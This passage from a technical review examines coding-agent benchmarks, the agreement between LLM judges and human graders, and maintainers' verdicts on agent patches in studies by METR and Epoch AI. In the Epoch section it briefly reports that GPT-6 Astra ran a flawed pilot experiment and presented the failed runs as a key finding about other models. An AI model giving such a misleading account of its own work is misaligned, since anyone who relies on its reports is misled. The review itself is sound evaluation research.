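The isolated code task supplies a working environment, so an agent can already run and repair its code. The main difference in a full run is that the agent must also set up the environment and write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied how writing tests affects agents' results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The study changed the instructions to encourage or discourage new test files and used the benchmark's official tests to decide whether each patch was correct.

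| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 had written test files on 2.4% of tasks and began writing them on another 93.2%. It solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved.

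This makes it unlikely that writing tests accounts for a rise of 0.30 or more in the dynamic score. The experiment doesn't rule out a smaller benefit, since the margin of error for Kimi K2 Thinking allows a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points without new tests. Agents could also still run existing tests and quick checks, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of running code in general. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a trial in which two agent set-ups could not use the repository's test runners. Without them, one solved 19 of 30 tasks instead of 17, and the other solved 17 either way. Thirty tasks are too few to detect a modest effect.

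The other half of the explanation, that nothing protects the code's structure, has more support. Orlanski and colleagues found that the average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7 as agents kept extending it. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gave agents the missing feedback. After each turn in which the agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions that were too complex and the changed lines that the agent's tests did not run. A control group received the same general instructions without the measurements.

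On SlopCodeBench, the reports cut GPT-6 Luna's erosion score (the share of complexity in large, complicated functions) from 0.70 to about 0.01. Erosion also fell for the other three models, and no model's results on hidden tests changed detectably. Agents can evidently keep code simpler when they are given measurements of it. Part of the improvement may be superficial, because splitting a function lowers the score even if the logic stays the same. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models.

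These results don't show that code structure got worse in SWE-Cycle's full runs, because the static code score barely measures structure. A lower score may only mean that a patch missed an edge case.

### The missing comparison

The published dynamic scores for code reflect simultaneous changes in the setting in which the agent worked and the way SWE-Judge graded the patch. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, there are results for only two of the four possible combinations.

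| Patches from | Isolated scale, developers' tests | Full-run scale, agent's or repaired tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated task | 0.57 | Unknown |
| Full run | Unknown | 0.90 |

The most useful missing figure is the one at the bottom left. To find it, a researcher would apply each full-run patch in the ready-made environment, run the developers' tests and score the result on the isolated scale, without telling the judge where the patch came from. A score near 0.90 would mean that agents write better code in full runs, while a score near 0.57 would mean that the rise came from the marking. The patches already exist, so this requires no new agent runs. Some of the developers' tests are faulty, but both sets of patches would face the same tests, so the faults should distort the comparison less than they distort each score.

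If some of the rise turned out to be real, the next step would be to find its cause by changing one thing at a time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses this approach for a related question. It compares agents that extend their own verified code with agents that extend the developers' verified code, under the same specification, budget and grader. A similar experiment on SWE-Cycle would give agents the same environment and issue, ask only half of them to write tests, and grade all the patches with the developers' tests.

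The fall in test scores needs a separate control in which agents do the isolated test task without seeing the developers' fix. This would show how much of the fall comes from not having the fix.

### Diagnosing the models

A single solve rate would have shown that all six models usually make at least one error in a full run, and that three of them do somewhat better than the rest. Gorinova and colleagues argue that such end-to-end results reveal a failure but don't identify the component that needs fixing. A developer who saw only Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12.3% might reasonably guess that installing software is the main difficulty, because most benchmarks leave that stage out.

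The separate scores show that the leading models' environments usually start, and that most of their lost marks come from incomplete fixes and tests that cover too few cases. A developer could have the agent list the cases an issue implies before it starts coding, then check both the patch and the tests against that list. This diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the code really works better in full runs.

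Kimi-K2.5's problem is instead its low static score for the environment, where it still earned 89.8% of the dynamic marks. In 117 of the 154 environment tasks it lost for reasons other than a timeout, the environment earned full dynamic marks. Its containers mostly work, but the script that should recreate them probably has gaps. Running `setup.sh` in a fresh container before the agent finishes would catch many of these gaps.

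MiniMax-M2.7 often fails at the first stage. It lost 100 environment tasks for reasons other than a timeout, and in 77 of them both the static and the dynamic score fell. Its median full run lasted 5.7 minutes and produced 1,900 tokens, fewer than it wrote for any of the three isolated tasks. The model may be stopping long before the work is finished. The scores can't confirm this, but a developer could check by reading the logs of a few of the shortest runs. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) recommends recording how agents work as well as what they produce.

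## Agreement between automated scores and human graders

A developer who acts on these diagnoses trusts SWE-Judge to score work roughly as a competent person would. Researchers test a judge by having people grade some of the same work and comparing the scores. The result depends on how they measure agreement and on whether the people saw the judge's scores before grading.

### Three measures of agreement

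Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same mark. A useless judge can score well on it if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose human graders find that an agent met 90 of 100 yes/no criteria. Judge A answers "met" every time without reading anything. Judge B reads the work but wrongly marks some criteria as met and others as unmet.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
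|---|---|---|
| Met criteria that the judge accepts | 90 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Unmet criteria that the judge rejects | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85.6% |

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept its own proportions of "met" and "not met" but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. For Judge A, pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. Judge B answers "met" 84 times, so pₑ is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772, and kappa is 0.128 / 0.228, or 0.56.

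Balanced accuracy takes the human labels as correct and averages two rates: the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. For Judge B, these rates are 91.1% and 80%.

Kappa also depends on the share of criteria that are met. If the agent had met only 50 of the 100 criteria and Judge B had made errors at the same two rates, Judge B's balanced accuracy would still be 85.6%, but its kappa would rise to 0.71. Kappas from benchmarks with different shares of met criteria are therefore only roughly comparable.

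### The human check of SWE-Judge

SWE-Judge follows an approach that Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). They gave a judge tools to inspect an agent's work and had it check 365 requirements across 55 software development tasks. The judge was about as reliable as their human evaluators and much better than a language model judging without tools.

Guan and colleagues had people check 946 of SWE-Judge's evaluations.

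| Work evaluated | Cases | Annotators agreed with SWE-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated task: environment | 143 | 99.3% |
| Isolated task: code | 113 | 95.6% |
| Isolated task: tests | 201 | 99.5% |
| Full run | 489 | 96.9% |

SWE-Judge and the script grader disagreed in 371 of the 457 isolated cases and agreed in the other 86. For each disagreement, annotators decided which was right. They chose SWE-Judge in 98.6% of the disagreements, the script grader in two and neither in three. All five exceptions concerned code.

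Annotators and SWE-Judge scored the full runs on the same six criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. A few marks were missing, and 99.1% of the remaining 2,903 matched exactly. SWE-Judge's mark was higher than the annotators' in 16 cases and lower in 10, which shows no sign of a strong bias in either direction.

Chance can't explain figures this high. Guan and colleagues don't report kappa, but even if chance alone produced 85% agreement on the full-run marks, 99.1% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94. A more serious concern is that the annotators may not have worked independently.

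For each dispute, the annotators received the issue, the agent's patch, the reference patch, the script's verdict and logs, and SWE-Judge's scores and written reasoning. They also received a language model's analysis of possible discrepancies. They were instructed to read SWE-Judge's reasoning before deciding. Because the script gives no reasoning, they read a full argument only for SWE-Judge's side.

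Asking annotators to choose between the two scores also favoured SWE-Judge. The script can only pass or fail a submission, so it is always wrong about a patch that deserves half marks, and annotators may prefer SWE-Judge's score just because it is closer. They sided with SWE-Judge in all 173 disputes about tests, but one of the published examples is the Vuls test, which should have scored 0 on the published scale and got 0.25 from SWE-Judge. Being preferred to the script is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than giving the right score.

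It is less clear what the annotators saw in the full runs. Guan and colleagues write that the annotators assigned their marks independently, but the annotators also flagged SWE-Judge marks that were too high, too low or based on something it had made up, so they must have seen those marks, perhaps before settling on their own. They agreed with all 482 of SWE-Judge's dynamic marks for code. The protocol lists execution logs among the evidence but does not mention annotators running anything themselves. More than half of SWE-Judge's full-run evaluations have no recorded test run, so in those cases the annotators may have had little to check the dynamic mark against.

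The annotators were three full-time professionals with computing-related degrees and over two years of Python experience, though 31% of SWE-Cycle's tasks are in other languages. They averaged about an hour per case. According to a separate description of the disputes, two graduate researchers labelled each case independently, but it doesn't explain how they relate to the three professionals. Two labels per case would make it possible to calculate agreement between people. Raw agreement would be of little use here, though, because two annotators who each picked SWE-Judge at random 98.6% of the time would agree on about 97% of cases.

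A second researcher rechecked 48 of the 946 cases without seeing the first label and found one mistake. With so few cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%.

Guan and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of how they chose the cases. They describe the 371 disputes as a sample in one place and as all the disputes in another, but elsewhere they count 3,267 disputes. They call the 86 undisputed cases a 10% sample, which implies about 860 undisputed cases. Adding the 371 disputes gives roughly 1,230 isolated runs, but the six models produced about 8,800. The annotated cases may therefore come from a smaller batch of runs, chosen by a method the paper doesn't describe.

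The paper also reports that annotators confirmed 85 of the 86 undisputed cases, which it gives as 97.8%. But 85/86 is 98.8%, and the per-task figures imply 84 confirmed cases, or 97.7%. The discrepancy is small, but these 86 cases are the only check on mistakes that SWE-Judge and the scripts share. They are consistent with a true accuracy of between about 92% and 99% on undisputed cases.

A better check would take comparatively little work. Two people could mark 100 full runs without seeing SWE-Judge's output, and the researchers could then compare the two sets of marks with each other and with SWE-Judge's.

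### Independent labels in RuVerBench

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected labels in this independent way. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, tests judges instead of coding agents. Each of its 2,458 items pairs a piece of work with one criterion, and the judge answers whether the work meets the criterion. Coding agents account for 843 items and research reports for 1,615.

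For the coding items, the judge reads a transcript, averaging 49,400 tokens, of what the agent wrote and did. Some criteria concern the result and others the agent's conduct, such as whether it read a file before editing it. The judge cannot run anything, so it has less evidence than SWE-Judge.

A team of hired annotators and an internal group each labelled the whole benchmark without seeing the other's labels or any judge's answers. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808. Both figures cover coding and research reports together. The researchers then settled each disagreement by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours of work.

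The agents met 698 of the 843 coding criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would be right 82.8% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which they calculate for each category of criterion and then average. The table shows some of the 18 judges, all models from spring 2026 or earlier.

| Judge | Coding | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.5 | 94.7 |
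| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | 92.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | 89.8 |
| Average of the two human groups | 90.5 | 94.5 |

On coding, the best judge, GPT-5.4, comes within about a point of the human average. That average combines scores of 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group, so GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group but worse than the hired annotators.

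The comparison is also biased towards the human graders, because their own labels determined the correct answers. Where the two groups agreed, their shared answer became the final one, so an automated judge that correctly identified something both had missed would lose marks.

Given these results, SWE-Cycle's 99.1% looks too high to be a measure of independent agreement. Two trained groups agreed on 90.4% of yes/no questions, while annotators using a three-level scale matched SWE-Judge almost every time. Easier questions may explain part of the gap, since confirming that an environment starts is simpler than searching a long transcript for a broken rule. They would not explain the near-perfect match on static marks for code, where a grader has to decide whether a fix is complete and its scope reasonable.

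The judges in RuVerBench made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole criterion. For example, one criterion required the agent to combine similar tests into a single test that runs with different inputs. GPT-5.4 judged this criterion met because the agent had combined some tests, even though other repetitive tests remained. At other times, judges added requirements that the criterion did not contain, such as particular wording.

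Different judges also made different mistakes. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, often treating optional conditions as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On average, pairs of these three judges shared only 20.6% of their errors. This suggests that a second judge from another company would catch many of the first one's mistakes, although someone would still have to decide which was right.

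### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues also tested three common ways of adjusting a judge, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. The first was to reword the instructions. Under a strict prompt, the judge was to answer yes only if the work met the criterion explicitly and completely. On coding, this prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A flexible prompt, which allowed equivalent wording, lowered the scores of five of the six models.

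The strict prompt therefore has no consistent effect, so anyone who uses it should first test it on their own judge. The exact figures are also uncertain. If the subset has the same mix of labels as the full benchmark, it contains only about 29 unmet coding criteria, and changing the answer on one can move the score by around two points.

The second adjustment was asking about several criteria in one call to save money. This made little difference for most judges of research reports, but it was very harmful for coding. With five criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full set of coding criteria, so a loss of that size would leave it no better than guessing. A likely reason is that the judge has to find separate evidence for each criterion in the same long transcript.

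SWE-Judge gives all six marks for a full run in one session, so the marks may influence one another. It can return to the files and run commands for each mark, which probably reduces this effect. Guan and colleagues could measure the effect by having SWE-Judge mark each dimension in a separate session.

The third adjustment was to ask the same judge several times and take the majority answer. If p is the probability that a single answer is right, the majority of three answers is right with probability

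p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This gives 0.896 when p is 0.8, so voting helps, but only 0.352 when p is 0.4, so voting makes things worse. Repetition reduces random errors but reinforces a mistake that the judge usually makes.

Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. On coding, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6 by 3.0. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on 19.8% of the coding criteria, and a single answer on those criteria was right 10.5% of the time. The majority of nine votes was necessarily wrong on all of them, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine answers to identify these criteria.

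### Human and judge agreement in SWE Atlas

RuVerBench did not include Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind SWE-Judge, but another benchmark, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence about it. *SWE Atlas* has 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests or restructure code. Artificial Analysis adapted the question tasks for its coding index. Across the three types, tasks average between 10 and 18 yes/no criteria, and a language model judges each criterion.

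Three expert reviewers audited each task, and the researchers removed any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. For restructuring tasks, the judge's instructions are to decide whether the described behaviour is present, not whether it is desirable.

To test the judges, the researchers collected 200 gradings by people and by three models.

| Judge | Kappa with human graders |
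|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.88 |

This good agreement supports the choice of Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge of clear yes/no criteria. With 200 gradings, each kappa has a margin of error of at least 0.07, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Raghavendra and colleagues don't report a kappa between human graders, which would show how much higher a judge could reasonably score. The result is also weak evidence about SWE-Judge's broader marks, because it is easier to decide whether a named helper function has moved to a shared package than whether a fix is complete.

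It is easier for a judge model to be consistent than accurate. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, its kappa with itself was 0.983, compared with 0.88 with people. In a separate test on 1,306 judgements, the kappas between three newer models ranged from 0.739 to 0.837. A team that checks only whether its judge repeats its own scores would therefore get a much higher figure than one that compares the judge with people or another judge.

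### Recalibrating and training a judge

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) found in *Trace2Eval* that a judge does not necessarily apply a human rubric as people do. They reconstructed 129 tasks from people's real sessions with coding agents. A judge marks each result 0, 1 or 2 on 11 dimensions, including whether the program runs, how readable the code is and how much work a repair would take.

They began by calibrating the people:

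1. Two annotators marked the same work independently and wrote down their reasons.
2. The researchers compared the marks, clarified the descriptions of each level, and repeated the exercise until agreement was high.
3. A third annotator read both sets of marks and reasons, inspected the work and gave the final reference marks.

The researchers then gave the judge the finished human rubric, but its marks did not match the human reference marks closely enough, so they rewrote its instructions over several rounds while keeping the human marks fixed. People could decide from experience whether a defect was serious, but the judge needed explicit rules about what evidence to inspect, where one level ended and the next began, and how to avoid penalising the same defect under several dimensions.

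After these revisions, the judge agreed with the reference on 93.0% of marks, compared with 92.9% for the human annotators. However, two marks count as agreeing whenever both are zero or both are above zero, so a judge that gives 1 where the reference has 2 still agrees. The measure therefore misses differences in how much partial credit was given. Agreement can also be high by chance. If nine marks in ten are above zero, a judge that never gives a zero agrees 90% of the time.

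Shi and colleagues report that the judge matched human graders' exact marks at least as well as the graders matched each other's, but only on some dimensions, such as architecture. They list agreement with people as a remaining weakness. Their agreement figures are probably too high, because they compare the judge with the same human marks they used to revise its instructions. Comparing it with human marks for new work would be a fairer test.

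Another way to adapt a judge is to train it. In *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for PRDBench, a benchmark of 50 Python projects that agents build from a written specification. Several of the researchers also worked on SWE-Cycle. They started with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and trained it on records of earlier evaluations. The judge agreed with people more than 90% of the time in "fixed-interface scenarios", which presumably means projects whose commands and function names are settled in advance.

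Many of PRDBench's 1,258 checks are very specific. For a program that chooses a warehouse site, one check requires the calculated longitude to be between 115 and 120. Another requires a chart with blue points for the shops, a red point for the centre, axis labels and a legend. Graders have little room to disagree about such checks, so the high agreement may be due as much to the criteria as to the training.

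Fu and colleagues contrast their result with PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers and whose judge reached at most 83% agreement with people. The two benchmarks use different tasks and criteria, so the gap doesn't show how much the training helped. Training does have a clear practical advantage, because the model's weights are public and a laboratory can keep using exactly the same judge.

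### Three-level marks

RuVerBench and SWE Atlas use yes/no criteria, while SWE-Cycle and Trace2Eval add a middle mark. In *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for research reports, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that agreement between people and language-model judges was about 20 points lower with a three-level scale (met, partly met, not met) than with yes/no answers. The result may not apply to code, where running the program can settle some questions, but it is directly relevant to the kind of mark SWE-Judge gives.

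Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a third option adds new ways to disagree even when the graders' opinions stay the same. Suppose two graders each mark 100 items as met (2), partly met (1) or not met (0), and they agree on 80. On 15 items, one gives 2 and the other gives 1. On the remaining five, one gives 1 and the other gives 0. Counting "partly met" as "met" removes the first 15 disagreements and raises agreement to 95%. Counting it as "not met" removes the other five and raises agreement to 85%.

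Raw agreement counts every mismatch as one disagreement, even though a judge that gives 1 instead of 2 has made a smaller error than one that fails good work outright. Lower agreement on a three-level scale therefore doesn't mean that the marks are less useful. A fairer comparison would also measure how far apart the marks are, as weighted kappa does.

The effect of uncertain middle marks depends on how a benchmark combines them. In a full run on SWE-Cycle, one level is worth one point out of 12. If the judge is too harsh about as often as it is too generous, most of these errors cancel out in the average over 489 runs. They do not cancel out in the same way in the solve rate, because a run must receive all six top marks to count as solved. Suppose a perfect run has a 90% chance of receiving each top mark, independently of the others. It would then receive all six only 53% of the time. At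 99.1%, the figure would be 95%. So if SWE-Judge is as accurate as its human check suggests, the solve rate is fairly safe from this kind of error. If its accuracy on individual marks is closer to the agreement between people in RuVerBench, nearly half of the perfect runs could fail to count as solved, while some imperfect runs could be counted as solved.

### Partial credit within and across criteria

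A benchmark can give partial credit within a criterion or across criteria. SWE-Cycle does it within a criterion, giving 1 out of 2 for a fix that is on the right track but incomplete. FrontierCode and the agentic rubrics from Scale AI do it across criteria, by adding up many yes/no answers. *ResearchRubrics* found that graders agree more on yes/no answers, which is a reason to be careful with partial credit within a criterion. The finding does not count against partial credit across criteria, which keeps the yes/no answers.

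SWE-Judge had to judge how much of the problem the incomplete PHPSpreadsheet patch had fixed. A rubric could instead have yes/no criteria for whether the original error is gone, whether references between worksheets work, and whether the existing tests still pass. Two graders could check each answer separately, and a developer could see from the answers what was left to fix.

Errors in yes/no answers still affect the total, but in a predictable way. Let q be the true share of criteria that an agent meets, and suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on both met and unmet criteria. The expected score is

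0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

An agent that meets 70% of the criteria would score 66% on average, and one that meets 50% would score 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order stays the same. This assumes the judge's error rate is the same for every agent. If the judge is more lenient towards one agent's style of work, the order could change.

Requiring every answer to be yes brings back the problem with the solve rate. If a benchmark uses a gate, people should therefore check the judge most carefully on the gating criteria, where one wrong answer from the judge can reduce the agent's score to zero.

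Partly correct work is still hard to grade with yes/no criteria. Someone has to decide whether a fix that handles four of five cases "handles the edge cases". Peng and colleagues told their annotators to answer no when any compulsory part was missing, but accepting partial evidence was still one of the judges' two main mistakes. Splitting the criterion into five cases makes each answer clearer, but it also makes the edge cases count five times as much in the total unless the criterion's author adjusts the weights.

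The larger drawback is that somebody has to write criteria for every task. SWE-Cycle avoids this by using one general scale. An agent can write the criteria with little effort, but as the Faros AI study showed, a patch's score then depends on which rubric the agent writes. Graders may agree almost perfectly on each answer and still get different totals because they used different rubrics.

Some three-level marks are already based on yes/no questions. On SWE-Cycle's isolated code task, the dynamic score depends on whether all the target tests pass and, if they do, whether any existing test newly fails. Graders who run the same tests should nearly always agree on the mark. The static score isn't based on yes/no questions, but two could replace it, one about completeness and one about scope. It would still be worth two points, and graders could mark separately the two faults that the middle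 mark now combines.

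## Whether experts would accept work that scores well

When two graders apply the same rubric to the same work and give it the same mark, their agreement doesn't show that the score is valid. Here, a valid score would reflect whether an expert, judging without the rubric, would use the work. If a rubric's only criterion were that a patch change fewer than 50 lines, graders would always agree, but many short patches are wrong.

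Most checks of automated judges measure how well they agree with people applying the same criteria. For ProjDevBench, Lu and colleagues had several people review the same submissions as the judge, under the same criteria. The judge matched the majority 85.2% of the time on whether a submission broke the project's rules (kappa 0.710). SWE-Cycle's annotators also used SWE-Judge's scale. FrontierCode tries to make its scores valid by having maintainers write the criteria, but that doesn't test whether a maintainer would accept the finished patch.

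### METR's manual review

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compared test results with a manual review of the same work. METR took 18 issues from two open-source projects: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each issue had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. METR built a working environment for every task and gave the issues to a simple agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the developers' tests. METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the developers' solution on GitHub.

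The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then picked one run per task at random and had time to review 15 of them by hand, four of which had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of fault and found at least one in every pull request, so they counted none of the 15 as mergeable.

| Fault | Runs that passed the tests | Runs that failed the tests |
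|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

Two of the tasks needed no documentation. Every pull request had at least three of these five faults, and three pull requests had all five. If each fault avoided earned one mark, the runs that passed the tests would average 35% and the others 17%, so partial credit would separate two groups that get the same result under the merge standard.

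Apart from problems with core function, the faults were about equally common in both groups. METR takes this as a sign that passing the tests reveals little about the rest of the work, though four runs is a very small sample. A rubric like SWE-Cycle's would catch the inadequate tests, but it doesn't score documentation or formatting, which are common reasons for rejection, so work with full marks from SWE-Judge could still be rejected for either.

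In one stdlib-js task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a string without splitting emoji and other characters made of several code points. Its function passed all 26 tests, but METR found four kinds of fault. The code was longer than the developers' version, didn't use an existing function that counts such characters, and included type checks the project didn't need. The code also checked whether the count was zero, which could never happen because the line above set it to at least one.

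The study has limits. METR's own staff reviewed the code, knowing that an agent had written it. Both projects are mature and have unusually high standards for documentation and style, which many private codebases do not share. None of the four test-passing runs produced mergeable work, but with so few runs, the true rate of mergeable work could still be as high as about 60%.

### Maintainers' decisions on SWE-bench patches

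METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), improved on most of these points. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 are probably the failing patches that METR had maintainers check separately.

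The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to the state before the fix. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, mixed in with the agents' work. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides every acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

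Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the rate at which patches passed the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The next table compares the two groups of patches. The agents' figures are approximate because they are calculated from METR's average gaps.

| | Agents' patches that passed the tests | Merged human patches |
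|---|---|---|
| Accepted as they stood | About 40% | 68% |
| Rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable | Just under 60% | About 85% |

METR summarises that roughly half of the test-passing patches are unmergeable even after the adjustment, but these averages imply a little over 40%.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the issue. So some rejected patches did not work, even though they had passed the tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many failures shifted from failed tests to quality problems alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

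METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact values are uncertain because most SWE-bench tasks are short, but METR considers the large difference robust.

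Some features of the design favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, although thin tests were the one fault shared by all four test-passing runs in the earlier study. The design also worked against the agents, because the maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks and may have recognised human patches that their own projects had merged, which would raise the baseline.

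METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audits give reason to doubt this, since OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. METR's check found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues, but the sample was small and not random, so the true rate could be close to one in five. That would narrow the gap considerably but not close it.

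METR's study covers one benchmark and one agent program, its newest model dates from September 2025, and the agents had a single attempt with no feedback. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. It found weak evidence that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

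### Reviewers who disagree

Maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged, so a rejection may be weak evidence that a patch is bad. Some rejections may reflect taste, and other maintainers might have rejected different patches.

METR compares AI patches with a baseline of human patches. The same reviewers judged both under the same conditions, so general harshness or inconsistency should affect both groups. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the resulting uncertainty. If the true baseline were anywhere from 54% to 80%, the adjusted gap would be between about 15 and 30 points. Noise in the baseline is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

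METR also checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue, and found no sign of either.

The progress ratings suggest that much of the disagreement is about final details. The maintainers refused to merge 32% of the human patches, but rated only about 15% as less than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This favours partial credit, because a small difference in taste can turn an acceptance into a rejection but should change a graded mark only slightly.

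It is unclear how often two maintainers disagree about the same patch, because METR randomly split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers instead of giving both the same ones. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the high figure for pytest could be due to the project, its patches or a strict reviewer. A better design would have two maintainers of each project review every patch.

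### Epoch AI's standard for employees

Epoch AI grades models on its own staff's work, and its results show that models can earn substantial partial credit without producing acceptable work. In an October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% each, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

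The two models were useless for unsupervised work by the pass mark, but they averaged 65%, or about two thirds of what Epoch AI asks of a person. Readers need both results, because the pass mark leaves out everything the models got right, and the average alone can mislead them into thinking that the models could take over about two thirds of the work.

Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the rubric items Epoch AI would use to assess a person, and that only 100% would mean a model could safely take over the task. The items a model meets may be the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

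In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A report with that mistake might still meet many rubric items, such as a clear structure and a complete set of runs, but anyone who relied on that finding would be wrong.

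No output was acceptable partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. A benchmark that removes tasks once models can do them will tend to show a pass rate near zero. The sample is also small. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks, which included graphic design and short research articles as well as coding and data analysis.

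A pass mark can show progress once models start to reach it. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and web applications, and measures the share of results that human evaluators judge at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

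### How much repair a rejected draft needs

Developers rarely merge even a colleague's first draft unchanged. They comment on it, then merge it once the colleague has revised it. Judging work by whether it is acceptable as is may therefore make a useful draft look worthless.

METR's earlier study has some evidence on this, because its reviewers estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request mergeable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. A draft saves time only if

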